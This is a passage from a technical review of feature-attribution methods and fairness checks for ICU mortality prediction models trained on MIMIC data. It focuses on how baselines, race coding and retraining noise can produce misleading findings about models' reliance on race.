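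| Method | AutoInt | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.401 | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Gradient | – | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.566 |
| Integrated gradients | – | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 0.465 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.456 | 0.628 | 0.613 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| Permutation | 0.454 | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.655 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 0.456 | 0.617 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.684 |
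| Feature ablation | 0.279 | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| ArchDetect | 0.251 | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.379 | 0.382 |

ArchDetect did best on every model, and feature ablation came second. The gradient methods beat random order clearly on the LSTM, the Transformer and the IMV-LSTM, but only slightly on the TCN. The IMV-LSTM's built-in importance scores reached 0.533, better than random order but worse than integrated gradients.

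Shapley sampling, permutation and occlusion did about as well as random order on the four sequence models and worse on AutoInt. On the LSTM, for example, their areas were 0.617 to 0.628, compared with 0.615 for random order. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for every setting to measure how much results vary by chance. Meng and colleagues report one figure per setting with no range, so differences of about 0.01 probably mean little. The lead of ArchDetect and ablation is much too large to dismiss as chance.

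The reason those two methods scored best is less clear. Ablation and occlusion are almost the same calculation, and would be identical if occlusion's blocks contained one input each, yet on the LSTM one scored 0.438 and the other 0.617. Meng and colleagues do not explain the gap, which might come from different block sizes or random baselines. ArchDetect is the only method for which they report a baseline of zero, so part of its success may come from the baseline rather than the formula.

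They repeated the comparison with a measure of trustworthiness, the average probability that a model assigns to the correct outcome. ArchDetect and ablation again performed best, but this adds little independent support because both comparisons use the same rankings and deletions.

ROAR also can't confirm any single feature's score. If the race column appears at each hour, it accounts for 24 of the 3,936 inputs, or 0.6%, while the first round of deletion removes 10%. A method could rank race far too high or too low and still outperform the others by a wide margin because it ranked blood pressure and kidney function correctly.

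### Comparison with clinical severity scores

Meng and colleagues also checked whether ArchDetect's top features made medical sense. They ranked the features for each patient, averaged the ranks over all patients and took the 50 highest-ranked features for each model. Any two models shared at least 40 of these features, and any two sequence models shared at least 44.

The study treats this agreement as necessary for ArchDetect to be correct, on the grounds that there is only one true set of important features. That reasoning would hold if attribution methods described the causes of death, but they describe models, and two accurate models can rely on different features, especially when many features carry the same information.

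The researchers then compared the combined top-50 lists with the features in six severity scores, including SOFA and SAPS II. The six scores use 37 of the available features, and ArchDetect recovered 26 of them. This is better than chance, because the combined lists contain 65 of the 164 features and a random selection of that size would have included about 15 of the 37.

The other 39 features on the lists include laboratory tests, oxygen flow, illness flags and demographic attributes. *MIMIC-IF* names age, sex, insurance, marital status and race among the features rated important in all the models. Designers of bedside severity scores have reasons to keep them short, so a listed feature isn't a mistake just because those scores omit it. But ArchDetect's list doesn't prove that a feature is necessary for the model's predictions.

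One of the 39, the flag for paralysis, is in AutoInt's top 50, but according to *MIMIC-IF* it is positive in only 2 of the 43,005 stays. A flag that is the same for practically everyone can't have contributed much to the model's predictions, so there is reason to doubt its rank. ArchDetect may rank it highly because the formula divides by the distance from the baseline, and so measures how steeply the output would change with the input, whether or not the input ever varies. The same problem could affect race entries that apply to few patients.

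Other methods gave race less importance. When Meng and colleagues averaged scores over all patients and hours, DeepLIFT and DeepLiftShap ranked age first among five demographic attributes, and race and sex last. The importance assigned to race in these models therefore depends on the method. The low rankings aren't strong evidence that race was unimportant, because both methods did much worse than ArchDetect in the ROAR test.

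### Repeated and correlated inputs

Attribution methods have trouble with inputs that carry the same information, and the 2022 data contain many of them. *MIMIC-IF* lists two columns each for haemoglobin, platelets, chloride and creatinine. Each creatinine column may get half the credit if a model weights both equally, but a column the model ignores may get none, even though it would have worked just as well.

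Demographic attributes are an extreme case of redundancy. Each patient's grid has all 164 features at every hour, so it presumably contains 24 identical copies of the race entry. Suppose a model raises the risk by 10 percentage points if any copy has a certain value. Ablation removes one copy at a time, but the other 23 still raise the risk by 10 points, so race scores zero. ArchDetect switches on one copy, which raises the risk by the full 10 points, so all 24 copies get full credit. If the model instead averages the copies, ablating one changes the risk by only about 0.4 points. Blood pressure is less affected because it changes from hour to hour, so each reading adds some information.

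Redundancy also affects the ROAR test. Hooker and colleagues warn that performance may not fall until every copy of the same information is removed. Removing inputs at random did little harm to the Transformer, whose area of 0.662 is close to its AUPRC of 0.686 with all inputs. A method that scores every copy of an important feature highly has an advantage, because ROAR then removes the copies together. This may be one reason for ArchDetect's success.

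A low score for the race column is also ambiguous, because the model may still get information about race from proxies such as a patient's language or insurance.

### Information in the pattern of removed values

Retraining has its own weakness because ROAR removes a different set of inputs for each patient, and the retrained model can learn from which ones are missing. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this "class information leakage" and demonstrates it for popular attribution methods. The risk is greatest when researchers replace every removed input with the same fixed value, because the missing inputs are then easy to detect.

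Meng and colleagues replaced deleted values with a fixed value, the training average. Suppose a method gives high scores to ventilator settings in patients who were on a ventilator. After the deletion, those patients all have exactly average settings, which marks them as ventilated and therefore at higher risk. The retrained model then performs better than it should, so the method looks worse than it is. Random deletion doesn't leak this information, so leakage could explain why three methods did worse than random order on AutoInt. The effect may be weaker for measurements that many patients never had, because Meng and colleagues had already filled those gaps with the same average.

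One remedy replaces the missing values with noisy estimates instead of a constant. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that this hides the pattern effectively in images. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which lists the 2022 MIMIC study among the users of ROAR, finds that both the original test and the version with noisy estimates are biased towards blurrier attributions. In an ICU record, a blurrier attribution would be one that spreads importance evenly over neighbouring hours, so a method that does this could score well whether or not the model uses those hours equally.

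### Later tests on health records

The later test most similar to the 2022 study had different results for Shapley methods. Fan and colleagues compared six attribution methods on three MIMIC-IV tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They trained three models for each task and explained the predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

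The evaluation measured two changes in the predicted probability, without retraining the models. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the inputs that a method ranks as relevant, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after removing the inputs that it ranks as irrelevant, and should be small.

Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, both beat random scores in all nine combinations of task and model. Integrated gradients beat Kernel SHAP in seven of them. SHAP was also slow, and would have taken an estimated 300 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality data. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one patient, and DeepLIFT each lost to random scores in three combinations. The most faithful method combined the model's attention weights with gradients. It works only on models with attention, where it beat integrated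 gradients in four of six combinations.

The strong results for SHAP conflict with the near-random results for Shapley sampling in 2022. The two studies used different approximations, data and tests, so either result could be right in its own setting. Hooker and colleagues' objection to deletion without retraining applies to Fan and colleagues' benchmark, and leakage is a problem for the 2022 study. Fan and colleagues did not test ArchDetect or feature ablation, so their benchmark does not check the two methods that did best in 2022. They also list the 2022 study among those without public code, which makes its results harder to reproduce.

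A Shapley method did poorly in another comparison. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tests TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, on a model that predicts length of stay. Removing the inputs that TimeSHAP ranked highest lowered the prediction by 0.003 on average, compared with 0.002 for inputs chosen at random.

Part of the disagreement comes from the lack of a common standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which classifies such methods, notes that researchers measure faithfulness to the model in several non-equivalent ways. One measure checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline's. Any method with the completeness property passes automatically. In the toy model, integrated gradients would pass this check with any baseline, even though race's share of the total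 depends on the baseline.

Some researchers instead ask a doctor to review the scores. In *SIM-Shapley* (2025), which presents a faster way to estimate Shapley values, an emergency physician reviewed the top-ranked features of a mortality model trained on MIMIC-IV emergency data. These included vital signs, age and chronic illness, and the physician found them plausible. Such a review can catch obvious errors, but it tests only whether the features are ones a doctor would expect. If a model relied on the "unknown" race entry, a method that correctly reported this would look less plausible than one that missed it.

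## Whether race matters more for some patient groups than for others

Researchers can average attribution scores within each patient group to see whether a feature matters more for some groups than for others. Meng and colleagues did this for their mortality models and concluded that the models "often rely on racial attributes unequally across subgroups". They based this conclusion on one set of rankings, in which race ranked highest for White patients. These rankings are weak evidence of unequal reliance, because the choice of baseline input or how the researchers coded race could produce the same pattern.

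### How the study ranked race within each group

Group importance is the average attribution score of one feature over the patients of one group:

g(i, A) = (1 / N_A) × Σ φ(i, j)

Here φ(i, j) is the score of feature i for patient j, and the sum covers the N_A patients in group A. If the race entry has scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07 for the three patients in a group, its importance for that group is 0.04.

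Meng and colleagues calculated it in four steps:

1. Score every feature at every hour for each patient, and drop any minus signs.
2. Average each feature's scores over the 24 hours.
3. Average the results over all the patients in a group.
4. Rank the features within each attribution method, with 1 as the most important. Ranks are necessary because the methods score features on different scales.

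They did this for the four sequence models but not for AutoInt. The groups were five races (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White and Other), two sexes, three marital statuses, four age bands and two types of insurance. Box plots show the ranks from the methods together. The caption refers to twelve methods but lists eleven.

Race ranked highest for White patients, sex for men, and age for patients aged 78 or over. The pattern was similar in all four models. Meng and colleagues do not give the underlying scores, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were in terms of predicted risk.

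They explained the age result by noting that old age strongly predicts death. This explanation doesn't work for sex or race. According to the counts in *MIMIC-IF*, 7.0% of men died, compared with 7.9% of women, and White patients died less often than Asian patients. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) reports the same order of racial groups in a different selection of MIMIC patients, with ICU death rates of 14.6% for Asian, 12.1% for White, 9.7% for Black and 8.4% for Hispanic patients. If race mattered most for the group with the highest death rate, it should have ranked highest for Asian patients.

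Race can rank differently in two groups even if its score is the same in both. For example, if race scores 0.05 in both groups, but 10 other features score higher in the first and 30 do in the second, race ranks 11th in the first and 31st in the second. Scores for clinical features such as blood pressure and oxygen flow depend on how ill the patients are, so race can rank higher in one group only because those features score lower there.

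### The same model with different baselines

A hypothetical example shows why the baseline matters. A linear model codes race as 1 for White patients, who make up 70% of the population, and 0 for everyone else. It adds 0.2 to each White patient's risk score and nothing to anyone else's.

With a baseline of zero, race gets a score of 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2 for White patients and 0 for everyone else, so the model seems to use race only for White patients.

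The race flag averages 0.7 across patients. Measured against that baseline, the score for race is 0.2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06 for White patients and 0.2 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.14 for others, so the model now seems to rely on race more than twice as much for patients who are not White. The model is the same, but changing the baseline has changed the group for which it seems to rely more on race.

| Baseline input | White patients | Other patients | Larger score, ignoring sign |
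|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.20 | 0 | White |
| Average patient | 0.06 | −0.14 | Other |
| A White patient | 0 | −0.20 | Other |
| Random number from 0 to 1, averaged over many draws | 0.10 | −0.10 | Equal |

All four rows are correct, but they compare patients with different baselines. The zero baseline represents someone who isn't White, so only White patients differ from it. Most patients are White, so White patients differ less from the average baseline than others do. An average baseline tends to give the majority group a low score in any dataset.

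A more direct test is to change each patient's race entry and measure how much the prediction changes. In this model, changing "White" to anything else lowers the score by 0.2, and the reverse change raises it by the same amount. The effect is the same size for every patient, so the model relies on race equally for every group.

A model can rely on race more for some patient groups than for others when race interacts with other inputs. For example, a model might use race to correct pulse oximeter readings, where the correction only matters for readings between 92% and 96%. If one group has more readings in that range, changing the race entry will alter more of its members' predictions. This difference between groups would be real and would appear without any baseline.

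Even this test depends on whether researchers report the change in log-odds or in probability. Many models add up their inputs in log-odds and then convert the total to a probability. Adding 0.2 to the log-odds raises a risk of 5% by about 1 percentage point but a risk of 30% by more than 4 points. Measured in probability, a model with the same race term for everyone would therefore seem to rely on race more in sicker groups. Reporting the change on both scales would show whether illness explains the difference.

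### Which of the study's methods the baseline affects

Seven of the eleven methods (integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientShap, DeepLiftShap, Shapley sampling, feature ablation and occlusion) compare the patient with a baseline that Meng and colleagues drew at random between 0 and 1. In the example, such a baseline gives race equally large scores in both groups on average, but a single draw can make the scores larger for either group. With a draw of 0.3, race scores 0.14 for White patients and −0.06 for others. With a draw of 0.7, it scores 0.06 for White patients and −0.14 for others. The article does not specify whether all patients shared one draw.

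ArchDetect used a baseline of zero. In the example, it gives White patients a score of (0.2 / 1)² = 0.04. For other patients, the formula divides zero by zero because their flag matches the baseline, so a program has to substitute a value, most likely zero. ArchDetect, which performed best in the study's tests, is therefore the method most likely to give a high score to whichever group is furthest from zero.

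Permutation has no fixed baseline, but its results are similar to those from using the average patient as the baseline. A White patient has a 30% chance of receiving the race entry of someone who isn't White, so the average change is 0.06, while for other patients it is 0.14. The two remaining methods, the plain gradient and its noisy version, have no baseline, and in the example both give every patient the same score of 0.2.

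Meng and colleagues write that the difference between groups appears with different attribution methods. If it appeared in the two gradient methods alone, the baseline could not fully explain it. This is the best argument for a real difference, but the article plots the methods together and gives no separate results for these two.

### Race as a number

The real models received all eight race entries in one column, not a White/non-White flag. The size of the table that AutoInt used confirms that the entries shared a column. It has 409 columns: three for each of the 122 clinical measurements, one extra for total urine output, and one for each of the 42 other features. Giving each race entry its own column would have added at least seven more.

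The models must therefore have received race as a number, but neither the article nor the preprint gives the numbers, and the code is not public.

The numbering of the race categories could greatly affect these scores. Common data-processing software numbers categories alphabetically, and *MIMIC-IF* lists the race entries in that order. If the codes followed it, they would run from 0 for "American Indian/Alaska Native" and 1 for "Asian" to 7 for "White". A random baseline between 0 and 1 would then be close to the code for Asian patients and far from the code for White patients. If the model's output rose steadily with the code, race would score 13 times as high for White patients (an average distance of 6.5 from the baseline) as for Asian patients (0.5), and White patients would rank first because "White" comes last alphabetically.

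Alphabetical codes would also fit some of the other results. Men would have a larger number than women because "M" comes after "F", and the oldest patients have the largest value for age. However, if women are coded 0 and men 1, a random baseline is equally far from both on average, so the coding would favour men only with ArchDetect or when the random baseline happened to be low. Insurance types would be coded in the order Medicaid, Medicare, Other, which would rank patients with other insurance first. But Meng and colleagues explain the insurance result by noting that Medicare patients are often elderly, which suggests that insurance mattered most for patients with public insurance.

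The result would also change if the researchers rescaled the columns so that zero represented the average, a common step that the article doesn't mention. With alphabetical codes, the average race code is about 5.9. White patients would then be closer to the baseline than Asian, Black or Hispanic patients, and the coding would lower White patients' scores. Coding may therefore have caused the finding, but the published details are insufficient to show that it did.

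### Missing groups, pooled methods and lost signs

Meng and colleagues left patients with unclear race entries out of the comparison, although race may matter most for them. A crude model that predicted death from the race entry alone would give each patient the death rate for that entry. Its prediction would differ from the overall rate of 7.4% by about 0.9 percentage points for White and Asian patients, 1.5 for Black patients, 2.1 for Hispanic patients and 7.7 for patients whose race was "unknown". The real models use far more information, so their differences may be smaller. The comparison therefore shows at most that race ranked highest for White patients among the five groups included.

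The box plots also give poor attribution methods the same weight as good ones. In the study's remove-and-retrain test on these four models, Shapley sampling, permutation and occlusion did about as well as random order. Meng and colleagues judged the six gradient-based methods no better than random on the TCN, which leaves only ArchDetect and feature ablation for that model, so agreement among the other nine adds little evidence. A method can be bad at finding the inputs a model needs and still give consistently higher scores to patients with larger race codes, because several of the formulas multiply by the input's distance from the baseline.

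Dropping the minus signs hides whether race raised or lowered the predicted risk. Suppose the race entry raises the predicted risk of every patient in one group by 3 percentage points. In another group, it raises the predicted risk by 3 points for half the patients and lowers it by 3 for the rest. Both groups have an importance of 3 points, but only the first has consistently higher predicted risks. The high rank for White patients could therefore mean that the models overestimated their risk, underestimated it or did some of each. A hospital that used predicted risk to allocate care would need to know which of these happened.

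### Tests that could settle the question

The easiest improvement would be to publish the race codes and the ranks for each method. If plain gradients and ArchDetect disagreed about which group ranked first, the pooled result would mean little.

Researchers could also easily test the coding explanation by numbering the race entries in a different order, retraining the models and recalculating group importance. If whichever group had the largest code now ranked highest, the original result would be an artefact of the coding. Coding would be an unlikely cause if White patients still ranked highest under several different orders.

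The best test of unequal reliance would replace each patient's race entry with every other one in turn, changing all 24 hourly copies at once, and record how much the prediction rises or falls. Researchers could then compare the groups without choosing a baseline. Some of the resulting patients would be unrealistic, such as one whose language is Kabuverdianu and whose recorded race is Asian, so the results would be more reliable for common combinations.

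### Accuracy in each group

To check whether the models worked equally well for everyone, Meng and colleagues split the test patients by each attribute and calculated the AUROC within each group. They repeated this for patients with lymphoma, leukaemia, multiple myeloma or metastatic cancer. The "lowest group" in the table is the lowest AUROC among the race, sex, age, marital-status and insurance groups.

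| Model | All patients: overall | All patients: lowest group | Cancer patients: overall | Cancer patients: lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInt | 0.900 | 0.832 | 0.795 | 0.546 |
| LSTM | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.842 | 0.726 |
| TCN | 0.937 | 0.883 | 0.832 | 0.696 |
| Transformer | 0.941 | 0.898 | 0.839 | 0.778 |
| IMV-LSTM | 0.955 | 0.918 | 0.884 | 0.845 |

Among all patients, the models' lowest group AUROCs ranged from 0.832 to 0.918. The models were more accurate for patients under 55 than for older ones, and differences between racial groups were small. The most accurate model, the IMV-LSTM, also had the smallest gap between its overall AUROC and its lowest group AUROC, while AutoInt was the least accurate and had the largest gap.

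*Implementing Fairness in Real-World Healthcare Machine Learning through Datasheet for Database*, a University of Waterloo thesis, similarly reports that a simple baseline model predicted deaths better than the leading model on the MIMIC-IV mortality task and was fairer across groups, though still somewhat unfair. Fairness across groups therefore depends partly on the model, not only on the records.

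Meng and colleagues found larger gaps between demographic groups among cancer patients than among all patients. The largest difference was 0.11 for cancer patients, compared with 0.08 for all patients, and was most pronounced for race. These figures summarise all five models, which differed widely. For AutoInt, the group of cancer patients with the lowest AUROC scored 0.546, which is 0.25 below the model's overall AUROC and hardly better than guessing. For the IMV-LSTM, the corresponding drop was only 0.04.

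The lowest results for AutoInt and the TCN match those for the smallest group, probably Asian patients. According to *MIMIC-IF*, at most 3,580 patients had one of these cancers, so the test set contained about 700. If 3% of those were Asian, the group had about 20 people and three or four deaths. With three deaths, moving one from the top of the risk ranking to the bottom changes the AUROC by a third, so the gap for this group could easily be due to chance.

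### How precise the group results are

Even without the restriction to cancer, some racial groups had too few deaths for a precise comparison of accuracy. The test set held a fifth of the patients, so it would have included about 385 deaths among White patients, 47 among Black, 21 among Asian and 16 among Hispanic patients. For a model with a true AUROC of 0.94, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about 0.02 for White patients, 0.05 for Black, 0.07 for Asian and 0.08 for Hispanic patients. Meng and colleagues report no margins of error. Their results are compatible with equal accuracy across racial groups, but also with fairly large differences for the smaller groups.

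Comparisons between patient groups can be unstable. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) tested three mortality predictors on 5,000 patients from eICU, including 210 Hispanic patients, of whom 10 died. One predictor had its highest AUROC for Hispanic patients (0.853, compared with 0.830 for White patients), while another had its lowest for Hispanic patients (0.861, compared with 0.875 for White patients). According to the paper, these numbers of patients are too small for strong conclusions about equity. All three predictors had a higher AUROC for Black patients than for White patients, but this is also uncertain because only 28 Black patients died.

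### Why AUROC was lower in groups with more deaths

Across the study's groups, mortality and AUROC had a correlation of −0.922, so the models tended to be less accurate in groups where more patients died. AUROC does not depend directly on how many patients died, so this pattern was not mathematically inevitable.

A likely reason is that survivors in high-risk groups look more like the patients who died. Many comparisons in the whole population are easy, such as one between an 85-year-old who died and a 30-year-old who survived. Those comparisons disappear among patients aged 78 or over. The same could happen among cancer patients, most of whom are seriously ill.

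The correlation is less informative than its size suggests. The groups overlap (an 80-year-old White man counts towards White patients, men and the oldest age band), so the reported p-value of less than 0.00001 is probably too small. It is unclear from the article whether the calculation included the groups of cancer patients, but if it did, much of the correlation could come from the contrast between cancer patients and everyone else. The pattern also may not hold for race. Asian patients had the highest death rate of the racial groups in the comparison, but three of the five models had a higher AUROC for the smallest group, presumably Asian patients, than for patients overall.

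Meng and colleagues also found that unequal group sizes had little effect on performance. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) supports this with experiments on eICU and MIMIC-IV. The researchers grouped MIMIC-IV patients by urgent, elective or emergency admission and trained mortality models on different combinations of these groups. Adding data did not help every racial group consistently, and alongside one improvement, accuracy fell by 0.1% for Black patients and 1.1% for Hispanic patients. The researchers concluded that balancing the data does not explain the gaps between groups.

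### What AUROC can miss

Meng and colleagues chose AUROC because it doesn't require an alarm threshold, works with rare outcomes and accounts for both missed deaths and false alarms. But it is a poor check for the kind of reliance that worried them. Shifting the predicted risks of a whole racial group by the same amount leaves the AUROC within that group unchanged, so the models could have relied heavily on race and still passed the test.

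When all patients share one alarm threshold, more of a group's survivors will trigger false alarms if using race raises the group's risk scores, and the model will miss more of the group's deaths if using race lowers them. Meng and colleagues did not report recall, false positive rates or calibration by group.

Al Noman and Hashem (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, compared several methods for making mortality predictions from MIMIC-IV data fairer. The same method could look substantially better or worse depending on whether they judged it by accuracy and AUROC, by recall, or by the false positive rate. They also found that results for one attribute at a time can hide different error patterns in combinations of race, sex and insurance, even in the larger combinations. The 2022 study looked only at single attributes, so it could have missed a problem that affected, for example, Black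 women with public insurance.

### Feature importance and the lowest group AUROC

Meng and colleagues also tested whether attribution scores could predict which attributes would have large performance gaps. For each of the five attributes, they plotted average importance over all patients against the lowest AUROC among the attribute's groups. They expected this lowest AUROC to be worse for more important attributes.

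The expected trend appeared with DeepLIFT and DeepLiftShap in all four sequence models. Both methods ranked age first, and accuracy differed most between age groups. They ranked race and sex last, and the lowest-scoring groups for those attributes did much better than the lowest-scoring age group. The other attribution methods showed no obvious trend, and neither did the other two fairness measures (the average AUROC over the groups and the AUROC of the smallest group).

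This is weak support for using attribution scores to find unfairness. Only two of the 33 combinations of eleven methods and three fairness measures showed the trend, and those two are hardly independent because they use closely related calculations. Each plot also has only five points, and age alone could account for most of the slope. A simpler explanation is that age strongly predicts death and older patients are harder to rank, whether or not the model's use of age causes the difference in accuracy.

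The low rank of race is also somewhat at odds with the study's emphasis on it, although a single column can score low when other inputs carry related information. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025) describes a model that predicts death within 90 days of a hip replacement. In that model, a set of measurements of patients' communities was about eight times as important as race, although such measurements often score low individually because they are highly correlated.

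### From "generally fair" to "unfairness"

The 2021 preprint and the 2022 article describe nearly the same results in very different terms. The abstract of *MIMIC-IF* calls all the mortality models "generally fair" and the IMV-LSTM's predictions the most accurate and unbiased. In the 2022 abstract, Meng and colleagues write that they "do observe the unfairness" and list unequal reliance on race as one of two examples.

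The results, including the AUROC figures by group and the correlation with mortality, did not change between the versions. *MIMIC-IF* already reported that race ranked highest for White patients, but left open whether this was unfair. The body of the 2022 article still describes the models as "in general fair", which contradicts its abstract.

The 2022 abstract's other example of unfairness is the difference in respiratory support between groups. That difference describes how the hospital treated its patients, which the models did not influence, so it is not evidence that the models' predictions are unfair.

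The data support the conclusion that the models ranked patients about equally well in the larger racial groups, and that the attribution methods gave the race entry different ranks in different groups. Both abstracts claim more than this. The study can't establish that the models are "generally fair" because it measured only how well they ranked patients within each group, and the smaller groups had few deaths. The higher attribution rank of race for White patients doesn't establish "unfairness" either, since it doesn't show that the models treat anyone worse, or even that changing the race entry would affect White patients more.

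### Attempts to repeat the finding

No published study appears to have repeated the group-importance comparison on MIMIC-IV or eICU. Barlas cites the finding and considers it likely to hold for other models trained on MIMIC-IV, reasoning that deep learning models pick up patterns in the data and that demographic attributes are probably correlated with death rates. This argument makes some reliance on demographic attributes plausible, but it gives no reason to expect race to matter more for one group. The same correlation could lead to equal reliance for every group, as in the linear model that adds 0.2 for White patients.

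Barlas also writes that the models' outputs showed disparate treatment by race, sex and age, but the original study found it in the hospital's use of respiratory support.

The study would be difficult to repeat exactly without its original code, and it used an early release of MIMIC-IV that counted some ward patients as intensive-care patients. A new study could avoid that problem by using the current release. It could also give each race entry its own column, so that no group has a larger number than another, and include patients whose race is unknown.

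## Adding, removing and shuffling the race column

Adding, removing or altering the race column and comparing the predictions measures reliance on race more directly than attribution scores do. In a large experiment on MIMIC-IV's emergency data, Licoppe and colleagues found that adding race to a model of hospital admission lowered the predicted probability by an average of 5.0 percentage points for Hispanic patients and 3.1 for Black patients, but did not change the model's overall accuracy.

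### Three tests of reliance

In a retraining test, researchers train one model with the race column and one without it, then compare the two models' predictions for the same patients. The difference shows what the column adds to the other inputs.

A shuffling test needs only one trained model. Researchers randomly shuffle the race entries among patients before the model makes its predictions, so that each entry no longer carries information about the patient it is assigned to. If the average prediction for a group changes, the model was using the race entry.

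The third test changes one patient's race entry and holds the rest of the record fixed. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) applies the same idea to medical images. A model can pass this test and still depend on race through proxies.

The tests can give different results on the same data. Suppose a hospital sees equal numbers of White and Black patients, admits 40% of the White patients and 30% of the Black patients, and records nothing else about them. A model without race predicts 35% for everyone, and a model with race predicts 40% and 30%, so the shift in the retraining test is 5 points for each group. Shuffling gives half of each group the wrong entry, which also shifts each group's average prediction by 5 points, to 35%. Changing one patient's entry shifts that patient's prediction by 10 points.

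Suppose the hospital also records language, and language matches race exactly. The model without race can get the same information from language, so the retraining test finds no shift. The model with both columns might use race, language or a mixture, and the results of the other two tests depend on which it uses.

| Test | What it measures | Shift with race only | Shift with race and a perfect proxy |
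|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | what the race column adds to the other inputs | 5 points | 0 |
| Shuffling | how far a group's average prediction depends on correct entries | 5 points | 0 to 5 points |
| Changing one entry | how far one patient's prediction depends on the entry | 10 points | 0 to 10 points |

A retraining test that finds no shift is therefore good evidence that the race column adds little, but weak evidence that a model trained with the column doesn't use it.

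### Retraining changes predictions by itself

Two neural networks with the same inputs will still make different predictions for some patients. Training starts from random weights and goes through the patients in random order. Many sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and chance determines which one the network ends up with.

Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this on MIMIC-III in *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*. They trained LSTM mortality models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes these chance choices. The models performed almost identically overall but predicted widely different risks of death for some patients.

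Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, used simulated patients to measure how much predictions change when a model is retrained. They trained each network 100 times on the same 500 patients, changing only the random seed. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of the predictions covered about 11 percentage points with a small network and 14 with a larger one. Accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between runs. When they also drew new training patients for each run, the ranges grew to 39 and 49 points. Logistic regression, fitted with a method that involves no randomness, gave the same predictions each time it was trained on the same data.

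The problem can be much worse in some tasks than in others. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each medical image classifier, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. The copies disagreed on 1.2% of the images for one combination of dataset and model, and on about 50% for another.

Averaging predictions over a patient group doesn't necessarily remove the noise from training, because one training run may give the whole group higher predictions than another. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites earlier research in which measures of fairness between groups varied substantially from run to run. A difference between a model trained with race and one trained without it may therefore be due entirely to this variation.

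### Predicting hospital admission

Licoppe and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. They used 376,211 emergency visits with complete and plausible data, trained the networks on 70% of them and compared predictions on the rest. The inputs included age, sex, time and mode of arrival, vital signs, the patient's main complaint and the triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). One network in each pair also received race, with a separate column for each of five groups, which avoided the numbering problem that may have affected the 2022 study.

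They controlled for retraining noise in three ways. First, both networks in a pair started from the same weights, except for the extra weights for the race columns, and trained on the same batches of patients. If race carried no information, the two networks would tend to learn nearly the same thing. This matching can't remove all the noise, because the extra weights start at random values and small early differences can grow.

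Second, they repeated the training 50 times and averaged the predictions. Averaging mostly cancels out chance differences between runs but keeps any consistent effect of race. The repeats used the same training patients, so they don't measure how much the results would change with a different sample of patients.

Third, they shuffled the race entries in a balanced version of the data and checked whether the shifts disappeared. To balance the data, they had duplicated visits by patients from the smaller groups until every group was as large as the White group.

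The table gives the average change in predicted probability, in percentage points, between the model without race and the model with it.

| Data | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.9 | −3.1 | −5.0 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Balanced | +3.2 | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Balanced, with shuffled entries | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

These figures come from the paper's results table because the abstract pairs the shifts from the balanced data with effect sizes from the original data, and later mislabels two effect sizes as percentages.

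Shuffling removed nearly all of the shift for White, Black and Hispanic patients. The networks were unchanged, so any shifts caused by retraining noise should have remained after the shuffle. This is strong evidence that the model used the race entry. The +0.8 for "Other" suggests that shifts of less than a point, including those for Asian and "Other" patients in the balanced data, are hard to tell apart from noise.

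Balancing the data hardly changed the gaps between groups in how adding race shifted predictions. Adding race raised predictions for White patients relative to Hispanic patients by 6.9 points in the original data and 6.2 in the balanced data, and relative to Black patients by 5.0 and 4.7. The shifts for individual groups changed more visibly. Hispanic patients had the largest shift in the original data and White patients had the largest in the balanced data, while the shift for Asian patients changed direction.

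The point of comparison changed. White patients make up most of the original visits, so a model without race learns an average admission rate close to theirs, and adding race changes their predictions only a little. In the balanced data they make up 20%, and the average is closer to the other groups' admission rates. The choice of baseline input affects attribution scores in the same way. A larger shift for one group in a retraining test is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the model relies more on race for that group.

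### How large the shifts are

Licoppe and colleagues describe the effects for White, Black and Hispanic patients as large, based on Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation (a measure of spread). By convention, an absolute value above 0.8 is large. In the original data, d was 1.00 for White, −1.23 for Black and −1.35 for Hispanic patients.

The meaning of these values depends on which standard deviation the calculation used. The paper's formula specifies the "pooled standard deviation", which would normally describe how much predicted risks vary between patients. But a shift of 5.0 points with a d of 1.35 implies a standard deviation of only 3.7 points, and the other groups' figures in the two unshuffled comparisons imply between 1.4 and 3.0. Predicted probabilities of admission must vary far more than that. A well-calibrated model with this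 AUROC and admission rate would have a standard deviation of around 25 or 30 points, and the d for Hispanic patients would be about 0.2, which is small.

Licoppe and colleagues probably calculated d by dividing by the spread of the changes in prediction, not the spread of the predictions themselves. If so, a large d means the shift was consistent, but not necessarily large enough to matter to patients.

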